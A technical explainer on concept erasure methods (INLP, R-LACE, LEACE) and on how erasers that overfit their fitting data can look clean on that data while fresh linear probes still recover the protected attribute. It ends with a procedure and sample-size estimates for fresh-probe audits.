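# Overfitting in iterative and adversarial concept erasure: INLP and R-LACE

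## What do INLP and R-LACE do?

Concept erasure removes a chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from the vectors a machine-learning model uses to represent text or images. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), from 2020, and Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (R-LACE), from 2022, each fit a matrix on labelled examples. The user multiplies every vector by this matrix, after which no linear classifier should be able to predict the concept. One motive is fairness, since a lender may not want a loan model to use an applicant's race. Another is interpretability, where researchers erase a concept to see how the model's behaviour changes.

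Both methods learn a matrix from a finite sample. The matrix can overfit, capturing random variation in the sample as well as the underlying pattern. Classifiers can then fail completely to recover the attribute from that sample, even though a classifier trained on new vectors still recovers it.

### Vectors, classifiers and projections

A model's vector for a word, a sentence or a picture is a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is often in the hundreds. The image encoders studied in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, all output 768 numbers per image. The individual numbers need not mean anything to a person. The protected attribute is the one the user wants to remove from the vectors. In fairness work it is typically race, gender or age. In the paper's medical case it is the presence of a chest tube in an X-ray, which would reveal a patient's past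 treatment.

A linear classifier computes a score wᵀx + b for each vector x and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Only the component of x along the weight vector w affects the score, so the classifier ties a concept to a direction in the space, as Pont and Garth (2026) put it in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. They measure how strongly the vectors encode the concept by how much the best classifier improves on the best constant guess.

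High raw accuracy can be misleading unless it is compared with chance accuracy, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. In He and colleagues' data, 1,423 of the 19,237 chest X-rays show a chest tube, so always answering "no tube" is right about 92.6% of the time. Chance accuracy is 50% only when two classes are balanced. Some studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of class balance.

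The orthogonal projection matrix P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the identity matrix, deletes a direction w from every vector. Px is the closest point to x that has no component along w. With w = (1, 1) and x = (3, 1), wᵀx is 4 and wᵀw is 2, so Px = (3, 1) − 2·(1, 1) = (1, −1), and wᵀPx = 0. After the projection, a classifier with weights w gives every vector the same score. No later step can undo the deletion, because many different vectors x share the same Px. A fitted transformation of this kind is called an eraser, and the number of independent directions it deletes is called the rank removed, which is one here.

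### Linear guardedness

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) uses "guardedness" to mean that a given family of classifiers cannot predict a concept from the erased vectors. Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess, though nonlinear classifiers may still predict it. In *Null It Out* (2020), where Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced INLP, the method reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

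Ravfogel and colleagues measure "better" by accuracy on a finite set of vectors. The set is guarded if no linear classifier is more accurate on it than always guessing the most common class. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an eraser of the same name with a closed-form solution, uses expected loss over a whole distribution, where a loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. It shows that for every convex loss, linear guardedness holds exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. Convex losses include those used in logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs), the linear classifiers that Ravfogel and colleagues use.

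One half of the proof assumes that every class has the same mean μ. A linear predictor's average score is then wᵀμ + b in every class. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at that average score, so a predictor that always outputs wᵀμ + b does at least as well as the linear one.

For the other half, suppose a binary attribute has class means μ₁ and μ₀, and let p be the share of examples in class 1. At the best constant guess, logistic regression has weights w = 0, and the gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). If the means differ, moving w slightly in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so some linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

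A linear classifier can still beat chance accuracy when the class means are equal, because accuracy does not correspond to a convex loss. Suppose every member of one class sits at 0, while three quarters of the other class sit at 1 and one quarter at −3. Both means are 0, so the optimal logistic regression predicts a constant, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of a balanced sample correctly. He et al. make the same point about AUROC. Equal means are still the natural target, since people mostly train classifiers by minimising convex losses.

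After a projection P, the class means are Pμ₁ and Pμ₀, which are equal exactly when P(μ₁ − μ₀) = 0. To make the means equal for a binary attribute, an eraser therefore has to remove only one direction, the difference between the two means. With k classes, the differences span at most k − 1 directions. *LEACE* proves that, in general, P must send every column of the covariance matrix between vectors and labels to zero. These results are about population means, which a user can only estimate from a sample.

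### INLP

INLP does not compute class means at all. It finds directions by training classifiers, and for a binary attribute it runs as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier, the predictor, on the labelled vectors. Call its weights w₁.
2. Project all the vectors onto the nullspace of w₁, the set of points x for which w₁ᵀx = 0.
3. Train a new predictor on the projected vectors, and project them onto the nullspace of its weights w₂ as well.
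4. Repeat until a new predictor does no better than chance, or for a number of rounds that the user chose in advance.

One round is often not enough. The first predictor's weights, w₁, may separate the labels very well without pointing along μ₁ − μ₀. The projection then leaves the part of the mean difference orthogonal to w₁, which the next predictor can use.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each round's weights are perpendicular to those of all earlier rounds. The projections therefore combine into a single projection, P = I − Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ/(wᵢᵀwᵢ), and n rounds remove n directions. The number of rounds can reach the hundreds, and they used 300 predictors on vectors from the language model BERT. Multiplying that many matrices accumulates rounding error, so their code adds up the projections onto the removed directions and computes the common nullspace from the sum.

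For fairness experiments, they changed the first step, because gender can be guarded across a whole dataset of biographies but not among the nurses alone. In each round, they trained the predictor only on examples from one randomly chosen class of the main task, such as one profession. This pushes the eraser towards guarding gender within each profession, but leaves fewer examples for learning each direction.

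### R-LACE

INLP is greedy, in that each round deletes the direction that works best for prediction at that moment, however many rounds follow. R-LACE fixes the number of directions, k, at the start and searches for the k directions whose joint removal hurts prediction most. For vectors xᵢ with labels zᵢ, the problem is a game over a single loss ℓ:

max over P of [ min over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θᵀPxᵢ) ]

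Here θ holds the predictor's weights, and P ranges over the orthogonal projections that delete exactly k directions. The inner minimum is the loss of the best linear predictor on the erased vectors, and the outer maximum picks the projection that makes this loss largest. A predictor with a constant term can match the best constant guess by setting θ to zero, so the value of the game is at most the loss of that guess. If the two are equal, no linear predictor on the erased vectors has a lower loss on the sample than the best constant guess.

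With squared loss, k = 1 and centred data, the game can be solved exactly by deleting the direction of covariance between the vectors and the labels. For a binary attribute, this direction is again the difference between the class means. There is no such formula for the logistic loss common in classification, so R-LACE uses gradient steps.

Gradient steps are difficult to use here because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, and a small step away from one leaves the permitted set. R-LACE handles this by enlarging the set. The projection P equals I − Q, where Q is the projection onto the deleted directions. Q has k eigenvalues equal to 1 and all the others equal to 0. The relaxed version lets each eigenvalue take any value between 0 and 1 as long as they sum to k. The matrices that satisfy this make up the Fantope, the convex hull of the rank-k projections (the smallest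 convex set that contains them all).

1. Hold Q fixed and take several gradient steps on θ that lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take several gradient steps on Q that raise it. After each step, move Q to the nearest point of the Fantope: subtract one constant from every eigenvalue, clip the results to lie between 0 and 1, and choose the constant so that they sum to k.
3. Alternate between these two phases for a set number of passes.
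4. At the end, take the k eigenvectors of Q with the largest eigenvalues and return the true projection that deletes exactly those.

For example, let k = 1 and suppose a gradient step leaves Q with eigenvalues 1.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.35 from each and clipping the results to the range [0, 1] gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0, which sum to 1.

Because of the final rounding, the eraser a user deploys differs slightly from the matrix the minimax game produced, but the two are close once the eigenvalues have settled near 0 and 1. Alternating updates are also not guaranteed to reach the optimum, so R-LACE checks intermediate projections on separate data and keeps a good one. On gender-removal tasks, R-LACE has brought linear classifiers close to chance by removing a single direction (k = 1), while INLP needed to remove many more.

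### Which data a probe gets

The fitting data are the labelled vectors on which the user fits an eraser. A development set is labelled data used to make choices, such as when to stop or which rank to use, but not to compute gradient updates. Test data are used for neither purpose. Ravfogel and colleagues used 255,710 training examples, 39,369 development examples and 98,344 test examples in their biography experiments.

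A probe is a classifier trained after erasure to test whether the attribute is still there. It differs from the predictor inside INLP or R-LACE, which is used only to fit the eraser. Two papers that report "a linear probe fell to chance" may describe different tests, depending on where each probe's data came from.

| Probe | Training data | Scoring data |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample probe | Erased fitting data | The same erased fitting data |
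| Transferred probe | Erased fitting data | New erased data |
| Fresh probe | Erased data that the eraser never saw | Further erased data, unseen by eraser and probe |

He and colleagues use both an in-sample probe and fresh probes. Within the training part of each fold, they assign 80% of the people to the eraser and 20% to an attacker who tries to infer the attribute. They hold back a tenth of each group for validation and score the attacker on a separate test fold. No person's images appear on both sides of a split. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) also uses fresh probes. It fits its erasers on training documents, then trains and tests the probes by cross-validation entirely within held-out documents.

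The usual train/test split produces a transferred probe unless extra data are set aside. This is only partly a test on new data, because the probe is trained on the erased fitting data. If those data have exactly equal class means, a probe that minimises logistic loss on them gives every input the same score, so it performs at chance on any data.

According to He and colleagues, chance accuracy on LEACE's fitting data is no evidence about new data. LEACE makes the class means of its fitting data equal, so an in-sample logistic probe at its optimum has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. INLP and R-LACE work towards guardedness by training predictors on the labelled fitting data, rather than by making the class means equal directly. INLP can stop because a new predictor has failed.

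Ravfogel and colleagues say that INLP assumes a sufficiently large training set from the same distribution as the test data, and they leave users to check this. They do not say how large is sufficient, but their biography experiments had a quarter of a million training examples. *C$^2$U in RAG* (2026), which studies removing concepts from systems that retrieve documents before answering, fits INLP and LEACE as baselines on 400 labelled rows per unit.

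## Why can the training data look clean while new data still reveal the attribute?

An eraser removes a direction estimated from a sample, and the estimate is always slightly off, so a small part of the true difference between the classes survives. In the fitting data, sampling noise can cancel this remainder exactly, which makes the classes look the same. New data have different noise that doesn't cancel the remainder, so the classes differ again.

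The simplest case has two equally common classes. Within each class, the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with identity covariance, so every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The true class means differ by a vector δ of length D. The user has n independent, correctly labelled examples, half from each class, and deletes the difference between the two sample means. How far the result applies to INLP and R-LACE is discussed at the end.

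### The gap that survives

The estimated difference is δ̂ = δ + ξ, where ξ is the sampling error. Each sample mean averages n/2 examples, so it has variance 2/n in every coordinate, and the difference between the two means has variance 4/n. Over d coordinates, the expected squared length of ξ is 4d/n.

With 10,000 examples, the error in any one coordinate is typically only 0.02. But across 768 coordinates, errors of that size add up to a squared length of 0.307, or a length of 0.55, which is not negligible beside a true gap of length 4.

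Nearly all of ξ is perpendicular to δ, because δ takes up one direction and the error spreads over all d. So δ and ξ are roughly the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with δ̂ as the long side. The angle θ between the true gap and the estimated one satisfies

sin²θ ≈ (4d/n) / (D² + 4d/n)

Projecting out δ̂ leaves the part of δ that is perpendicular to δ̂, which has length D sin θ. This is the residual mean gap, the difference between the class means that remains in the population after erasure. Calling its length r,

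r² ≈ D²(4d/n) / (D² + 4d/n)

When D² is much larger than 4d/n, r² tends to 4d/n and no longer depends on the strength of the original signal. The direction of a longer δ is easier to estimate, so the angle is smaller, but the same angle leaves more of a longer vector behind, and the two effects cancel. When D² is much smaller than 4d/n, r² tends to D², because the eraser has deleted an almost random direction and left the attribute almost intact.

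On new data, the erased vectors still have variance 1 in every remaining direction, and their class means lie r apart. The best linear classifier projects each vector onto the line through the two means and puts its threshold halfway between them. Its accuracy is Φ(r/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Before erasure, the means lie D apart and the accuracy is Φ(D/2), which is Φ(2) = 97.7% for D = 4.

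The table gives the best linear accuracy on new data for d = 768.

| Fitting examples | 4d/n | D = 1 | D = 4 | Limit for very large D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 69.1% | 97.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3.072 | 66.8% | 78.9% | 81.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.307 | 59.6% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 53.4% | 53.5% | 53.5% |

With D = 4 and 10,000 examples, the estimated direction is only about 8 degrees off, but a linear classifier still gets 61% of new cases right. With D = 1 and 1,000 examples, erasure has almost no effect. These figures vary little between samples, because the squared length of ξ varies by only about 5% when d is 768. Bringing the classifier within one percentage point of chance requires about 1.2 million examples. With a quarter of a million, roughly the size of the biography dataset to which Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP, the classifier's accuracy after this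 mean-difference erasure would be about 52%.

The Gaussian assumption is needed only to convert a gap into an accuracy. Identity covariance is also unnecessary when the gap is strong. The error in a sample mean is exactly proportional to the spread of the data in each direction, so the squared gap is still about 4d/n for a classifier that accounts for the spread. Independence matters more than either assumption. Ten photographs of one person give less information about the class mean than photographs of ten people, so the effective n can be well below the number of rows.

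### Unequal classes and a check on synthetic data

He and colleagues reach the same scaling for LEACE. They work in whitened coordinates, which rescale the data to make the within-class covariance roughly the identity, and they allow the classes to differ in size. If a share p of the n examples is positive, the squared residual is about (d − 1)/(n p(1 − p)). For balanced classes this is 4(d − 1)/n, the strong-signal limit above. The −1 appears because the eraser removes any error along the direction it deletes.

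They present this as an order-of-magnitude argument and convert the gap into an AUROC of Φ(√((d − 1)/(2n p(1 − p)))). For balanced classes and d = 768, this gives 0.89, 0.65 and 0.55 at the three sample sizes in the table. They use the formula only as a rough upper reference, because a real attacker must also estimate the residual direction from limited data.

Rare attributes are harder to erase because of the factor p(1 − p). In the chest X-rays used by He and colleagues, 7.4% of the images show a tube, so 1/(p(1 − p)) is 14.6, compared with 4 for a balanced sample. The eraser leaves as much behind as one fitted on a balanced sample little more than a quarter the size. When positives are very rare, n p(1 − p) is close to the number of positives, and the total sample size hardly matters. They also fit a variant of LEACE that estimates a separate direction within each diagnosis group. Among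 patients without a collapsed lung, only about 100 positives are available to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions, so the squared error is about 7.7. By the fuller formula, the eraser then removes more than half of the squared gap only if D exceeds about 2.8.

The same arithmetic suggests a weakness in the fairness variant of INLP, which trains each predictor on a single profession. The problem would be worst in professions with very few women or very few men.

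In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the simple case. They drew Gaussian vectors with 1,024 coordinates and labelled each one by the sign of its first coordinate, so deleting that coordinate would remove the concept completely. They instead deleted the direction of the difference between the two class means, estimated from a balanced sample. They then trained a new logistic attacker on 2,000 further vectors and tested it on 2,000 more. Over ten random seeds, the attacker's AUROC was 0.881 when the direction was estimated from 100 examples and 0.572 when it was estimated from 8,000.

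In their set-up, a sign fixes the labels, so the true gap has D² = 8/π. By the geometry above, the best remaining linear score then has an AUROC of 1/2 + (2/π)·arcsin(sin θ/√2), which is 0.98 for 100 fitting examples and 0.69 for 8,000. The measured values are lower, as expected when an attacker has only 2,000 examples to search about a thousand dimensions. An attacker that used the mean difference of its own 2,000 examples as weights would reach about 0.58 in the 8,000-example case, close to the measured 0.572. So the residual can be large even when the concept occupies exactly one direction, and a probe's success after erasure does not by itself mean that the model stored the concept in several places.

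### Why a probe trained on the fitting data finds nothing

Let P be the projection that deletes δ̂, so that Pδ̂ = 0. Since δ̂ = δ + ξ, it follows that

Pδ = −Pξ

The left side is the residual mean gap, a real difference between the classes. The right side is the negative of the sampling error that remains in the fitting data after erasure. In the fitting data, the real gap and the sampling error sum to zero.

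A linear probe trained on the fitting examples therefore cannot achieve a lower loss on them than a constant prediction. *LEACE* proves that equal class means give linear guardedness for any distribution, including the one that consists of just the n fitting examples. This holds even with more coordinates than examples, when a linear classifier can ordinarily separate any labelling perfectly. Perfect separation would put the two class means on opposite sides of the boundary, which is impossible because the projection makes them equal.

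A transferred probe does no better, even though the new data it is scored on contain the gap Pδ. Jin and colleagues point out that a logistic attacker in this position has a training gradient of zero at zero weights. They therefore treat its test AUROC of exactly 0.500 as an algebraic check on the code, not as evidence of whether the concept is gone. A transferred probe would have scored 0.500 even against their eraser fitted on 100 examples, where the fresh attacker reached 0.881.

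A train/test split, the standard defence against overfitting, does not reveal the problem in this case. An ordinary classifier that has overfitted makes errors on the test set. Here the eraser has overfitted, and it has removed the training signal that the probe would need to learn to detect the attribute in the test set.

In a new training set, the gap is Pδ + Pξ′. The new error ξ′ is independent of ξ, so it does not tend to cancel Pδ. The weights of a probe trained on these data therefore point, on average, along the residual gap Pδ, and with enough examples the probe predicts the attribute better than chance.

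Only a probe that minimises a convex loss is completely unable to detect the attribute in the training data. A threshold chosen to maximise accuracy may still beat chance on the same data, as in the earlier example with equal means.

### Cross-validation can fall below chance

A user who has only the erased fitting data might train a probe on one half and score it on the other, but the probe can do worse than guessing.

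Suppose each half is balanced. The class gap in the whole erased sample is zero, and it is the average of the gaps in the two halves, so if the first half has gap g, the second must have gap −g. A probe trained on the first half learns that class 1 lies in the direction g, but in the second half class 1 lies in the direction −g.

For Gaussian data with identity covariance, the squared length of g is about 4d/n, and a probe that uses g as its weights has accuracy Φ(−√(d/n)) on the other half. With 768 dimensions, this is 19% for 1,000 examples, 39% for 10,000 and 46.5% for 100,000. The accuracy does not depend on the length D, so vectors that never contained the attribute would give the same result. The reversal is therefore not evidence of leakage.

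Using more folds lowers the accuracy further. In five-fold cross-validation, if four fifths of the data have a gap g, the remaining fifth must have a gap of −4g for the overall gap to be zero. With k balanced folds, the accuracy is Φ(−√((k − 1)d/n)). For five folds, this is 4%, 29% and 43% at the three sample sizes.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found this effect in brain imaging. They wanted to predict gender from the MRI scans of 217 people without relying on brain size, which is larger on average in men. A common remedy, confound regression, fits a line relating each scan feature to brain size and subtracts it. When they applied it once to the whole data set before ten-fold cross-validation, performance fell significantly below chance in every white-matter analysis and some grey-matter ones.

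When the same procedure was run on simulated data with no signal, accuracy dropped as the confound became more correlated with the target and as the number of features grew. It reached 0% with 1,000 features and a confound identical to the target. In that case, confound regression subtracts the sample difference between the classes from every feature, which equalises the sample means as the mean-difference eraser does. The k-fold formula also approaches zero when features far outnumber examples.

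Snoek and colleagues trace the failure to features whose correlations with the target have opposite signs in the training and test data. Across 500 sets of random data, their measure of this mismatch correlated with accuracy at −0.93. Some mismatch occurs by chance in any random data. Regressing out the confound on the whole data set makes the mismatch systematic, because it pulls the overall correlations closer to zero than chance would leave them.

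The proposed remedy is to estimate the regression on the training part of each fold and apply it unchanged to the test part. With this change, accuracy on the simulated data returned to chance at every confound strength. On the real scans, performance was about 70%, compared with about 85% without controlling for brain size.

Refitting an eraser inside each fold would also remove the reversal, but it would not validly test the eraser. A probe trained on the same part of the fold as the eraser is a transferred probe, and when the sample means are equal, it scores at chance whatever remains in the vectors. Snoek and colleagues avoid this problem because they predict gender after removing brain size, and the two variables overlap only partly. Testing an eraser involves predicting the same attribute that it removed, so training the probe requires a third set of data.

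### What carries over to INLP and R-LACE

The identity Pδ = −Pξ requires only that Pδ̂ = 0, so it holds for any projection P that equalises the sample means, regardless of the procedure used to find P.

The same derivation applies to R-LACE with a binary attribute and one direction to delete, if training solves the minimax game exactly. With logistic loss, the game reaches the loss of the best constant guess only when the projected sample means are equal, and a projection that deletes one direction can make them equal only by deleting δ̂. An ideal R-LACE run therefore returns the same eraser as above, and accuracy on new data is again 61% at n = 10,000 and D = 4.

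Further updates cannot improve on that solution. The predictor's best weights θ are zero because the erased sample has no gap. With θ = 0, the loss is the same for every P, so the eraser's gradient is also zero. The residual gap Pδ contributes to neither gradient, so longer training would not remove it. Actual runs only approximate the optimum, and their final direction may differ from δ̂, so applying the figures to them extends the argument.

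INLP needs more care, because it usually deletes many directions and may stop before the sample means are equal. At any round, the gap that new data will show is

Pδ = Pδ̂ − Pξ

The term Pδ̂ is the gap that remains in the fitting data, and the next predictor can use it to find another direction. Once Pδ̂ reaches zero, the next logistic predictor has zero weights, so there is no direction to delete. The term Pξ is sampling error, which cannot be distinguished from signal using the fitting data.

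If INLP reaches that point, δ̂ lies within the space it has removed, so what remains of δ is no longer than what would remain after deleting δ̂ alone. How much shorter it is depends on the other directions INLP deletes. As a rough illustration, suppose INLP deletes 300 of 768 directions, as it might well do for reasons that have little to do with the size of the concept, and suppose the other 299 are random relative to the residual. With n = 10,000 and D = 4, the best linear accuracy on new data falls from 60.8% after deleting δ̂ alone to 58.5%. Real INLP directions are not random, because every predictor trains on the same noisy sample. The synthetic experiment by Jin and colleagues does not settle the true figure, because it tested mean projection.

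Tracking the predictor's accuracy on a development set does not solve the problem for either method, because the predictor is still trained on the erased fitting data, which makes it a transferred probe. Its score is informative early in fitting, while the sample still contains a gap it can learn. Once that gap reaches zero, the predictor also scores at chance on the development set, however large Pδ is.

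## How can overfitting be told apart from other failures of erasure?

If a probe can predict a protected attribute from erased vectors, the eraser may have overfitted, but there are other possible causes. Fitting may have stopped too soon. The probe may be nonlinear, in which case linear guardedness offers no protection. The attribute may also remain only within some group of people, or only in a kind of text absent from the fitting data. The right fix depends on the cause, because more labelled examples reduce overfitting but don't remove a nonlinear pattern.

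A user can find the cause by elimination, first testing a linear probe on the fitting data. If the probe can still predict the concept, the eraser has not fully removed it even from the data it was fitted on. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), which introduced R-LACE, gives a clear example. After one round of INLP on BERT vectors of biographies, a classifier still identified gender with 98.98% accuracy, against a chance accuracy of 53.52%. A probe would detect that much remaining gender information on the fitting data too.

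If the linear probe cannot predict the concept on the data used to fit the erasure, the user trains a fresh linear probe on new data from the same distribution. If the fresh probe succeeds, the erasure has overfit. Other explanations become likely only if the fresh probe also fails despite having enough data to detect any remaining linear information about the concept.

| Result | Cause | Example |
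|---|---|---|
| A linear probe succeeds on the fitting data | Unfinished fitting | One round of INLP on BERT biographies left gender readable at 98.98% (Ravfogel and colleagues, R-LACE paper) |
| A linear probe fails on the fitting data, but a fresh one succeeds on the same distribution | Overfitting | Mean projection fitted on 100 synthetic examples left a fresh probe with an AUROC of 0.881 (Jin and colleagues) |
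| Only a nonlinear probe succeeds | The guarantee covers linear classifiers only | After INLP on GloVe word vectors, a linear SVM scored 49.3% and a small neural network 85.0% (Ravfogel and colleagues, INLP paper) |
| A linear probe succeeds only within a subgroup | The guarantee covers the population as a whole | LEACE on chest X-rays left chest tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis (He and colleagues) |
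| A linear probe succeeds only in another domain | Distribution shift | Hypothetical: a user fits an eraser on biographies and applies it to tweets |

Several causes can operate at once, so finding one does not rule out the others.

### Unfinished fitting

The in-sample score is hard to interpret when the vectors have many coordinates. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) points out that a classifier's accuracy on its own training data can then reach 100% for both the true labels and shuffled labels. This cannot happen once the class means are exactly equal, but INLP may stop before that point. In that case, a high in-sample score shows that the sample means still differ, but not whether the difference is signal or noise.

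The distance between the two class means helps distinguish overfitting from incomplete erasure. For balanced classes with identity covariance, sampling error alone produces a squared distance of about 4(d − k)/n between the sample means after k directions are removed. A much larger distance indicates that some of the real signal remains, while a much smaller one indicates that the eraser has begun to cancel noise.

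Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested for overfitting in a related method. They trained a neural network to turn tweets into vectors while training an opposing classifier to predict the writer's race, gender or age from those vectors. The network learned to make the classifier fail. INLP and R-LACE change only a network's output, not the network itself, but R-LACE also trains against an opposing classifier.

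In the race experiment, the adversarial classifier was 49.0% accurate after 50 passes through the data (chance was 50%). A new probe with the same architecture, trained and scored on the same data sets, reached 56.0%. Across four combinations of main task and attribute, new probes scored between 56.0% and 63.1%.

Elazar and Goldberg suspected that the network had removed the attribute only from its own training data. To check, they trained probes on 90% of that data and scored them on the other 10%, expecting about 50% if the suspicion was correct. The probes scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the fitting was incomplete and the attribute was still present even in the training data. The previous section's arithmetic strengthens this result, because linear probes trained on one part of the fitting data and scored on the rest fall below chance when the means have been equalised.

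Accuracy for race was 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in training. Within the training data, the probe for race was about 12 points more accurate than the adversarial classifier. The leak was therefore no smaller within the training data than on the unseen tweets, so there is no sign of overfitting in addition to underfitting.

In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this when they trained BERT in the same adversarial way. The opposing classifiers' accuracy fell close to chance during training, but new classifiers recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy.

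### Leaks outside the guarantee

A nonlinear probe can separate two classes even when their means are equal. Suppose a feature x is 0 for every member of one class, while in the other class it is −1 for half the members and 1 for the rest. Logistic regression fails because both means are 0, but the absolute value of x separates the classes perfectly. A neural network can compute this value with two hidden units, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Fitting the erasure on more data would not help, because the true means are already equal.

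After INLP, a network with one hidden layer recovered gender from GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors, with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, scored at chance on the same erased vectors. The failure of one nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence that others will fail. After R-LACE, both kinds of classifier recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy, possibly because INLP ran for 35 rounds, whereas R-LACE can stop linear classifiers from recovering gender by removing a single direction, which leaves more of the original structure in place.

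A nonlinear probe can also use a linear residual, so its success on new data does not by itself rule out overfitting. If the linear result is unclear, the user can refit the eraser on more data, which should reduce a leak caused by overfitting but leave a purely nonlinear leak about the same. In the Gaussian example with d = 768 and D = 4, doubling the fitting examples from 10,000 to 20,000 lowers the best linear accuracy on new data from 60.8% to 57.7%.

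Subgroup leaks arise when differences cancel across groups. Suppose women's vectors differ from men's by g among nurses and by −g among surgeons, and all four groups are the same size. The overall difference is zero, so an eraser fitted on everyone has nothing to delete, yet a linear probe still predicts gender well among the nurses.

A leak within a subgroup can come from sampling error as well as from the lack of a subgroup guarantee. To separate the two causes, He and colleagues refitted their erasers on data that included the X-rays they would score, which removes most of the sampling error. Among patients without a collapsed lung, refitting lowered the linear attacker's AUROC after ordinary LEACE only from 0.608 to 0.564, so much of that leak came from the lack of a subgroup guarantee. For the variant that erases within each diagnosis, the AUROC fell from 0.651 to 0.502, which points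 to sampling error.

In a new domain, the difference between the class means may point in another direction, δ′. An eraser P that perfectly removes the original difference, δ, would still leave Pδ′ behind. To detect this, the user keeps the eraser fixed and trains a new probe in each domain. If the probe trained in the original domain fails and the one trained in the new domain succeeds, the cause is distribution shift.

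### How to run the fresh-probe test

1. Before any processing, divide the people or documents into three parts: one for the eraser, one for training the probe and one for scoring it.
2. Fit the eraser on its own part and freeze it. Any scaling, dimensionality reduction, choice of rank or choice of stopping point must also use only this part.
3. Apply the eraser to the other two parts. Train the probe on one of them, holding back some examples to tune its settings.
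4. Score the probe once on the last part.
5. Shuffle the attribute labels in the probe-training data, retrain the probe and score it again. Repeat this many times to learn what scores arise by luck.
6. Compute an interval for the real score by resampling people or documents.

Splitting by person matters when each person contributes many rows. The Twitter data that Elazar and Goldberg used for gender and age came from 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If one user's tweets fall on both sides of a split, a probe can learn to identify that user by their habits and output the gender label attached to them in the training data.

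Tuning a probe's regularisation matters because a probe in hundreds of dimensions easily fits noise in its training data. He et al. fix the regularisation of their linear attacker in advance, so a better-tuned attacker might find somewhat more information about the concept than they report.

The shuffled scores form a permutation null, the range of results to expect when the labels carry no information. If b of B shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1). When all of a person's rows have the same label, shuffling labels row by row would make the null too narrow, so the shuffle should reassign labels person by person.

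To test for leaks within diagnosis groups, He and colleagues shuffle labels within each diagnosis, which preserves the link between diagnosis and chest tubes. They count a leak as detected only if it exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled scores, with a minimum margin of 0.02 AUROC. On the X-rays, 20 shuffles gave a margin of 0.0785. The 97.5th percentile of 20 values is close to their maximum, so several hundred shuffles would give a steadier threshold.

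*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) shows that with balanced classes, independent rows and no signal, accuracy on s scoring examples is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√s). To be significantly above chance at the 5% level, a score must therefore exceed 52.6% with 1,000 scoring examples, or 50.8% with 10,000.

He and colleagues compute the intervals by resampling patients or photographed people 1,000 times within each test fold. They do not retrain the probe on each resample, so the intervals leave out the variation that retraining would add.

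### How small a leak can the test find?

A fresh probe must learn the direction of the residual gap from a limited sample, so it can score near chance even when a leak exists. Take the Gaussian set-up of the previous section, with a residual gap of length r, and a probe that uses the mean difference of m balanced training examples as its weights. These weights are the true gap plus an error of squared length 4d/m, so their total squared length is about r² + 4d/m. Measured along the weights, the classes lie only r²/√(r² + 4d/m) apart. With the threshold halfway between them, the accuracy is

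Φ( r² / (2√(r² + 4d/m)) )

*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) gives an equivalent formula for Gaussian classes with a known covariance. As m grows, the accuracy approaches Φ(r/2), the best possible value.

The chance of detecting the leak, called the power of the test, also depends on the number of scoring examples, s. If the probe's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the power as Φ((ε√s − z/2)/√(1/4 − ε²)), where z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table combines the two formulas for d = 768 and D = 4.

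| Fitting examples | Best linear accuracy | Accuracy of a probe trained on 1,000 examples | Chance of detection with 1,000 scoring examples | Fresh examples needed for an 80% chance, half for training and half for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.9% | 70.6% | over 99% | about 290 |
| 10,000 | 60.8% | 53.3% | 66% | about 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 53.5% | 50.35% | 8% | about 24,000 |

An audit that trains a probe on 1,000 examples and scores it on 1,000 would almost certainly detect a leak from an eraser fitted on 1,000 examples. If the eraser were fitted on 100,000, the audit would detect the leak only 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. An attacker with far more labelled data could still reach 53.5% accuracy against that eraser, so the auditor needs at least as many probe-training examples as a realistic attacker could collect.

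The auditor's split between training and scoring data also matters. With only 1,000 examples to train the probe, detecting the leak in the last row with 80% probability would take about 130,000 scoring examples. An even split needs only about 24,000 examples in total, because a better-trained probe produces a larger effect. In each row, the total for an even split is roughly a quarter of the number of fitting examples. These figures assume independent examples and a known covariance, so a real audit would probably need more.

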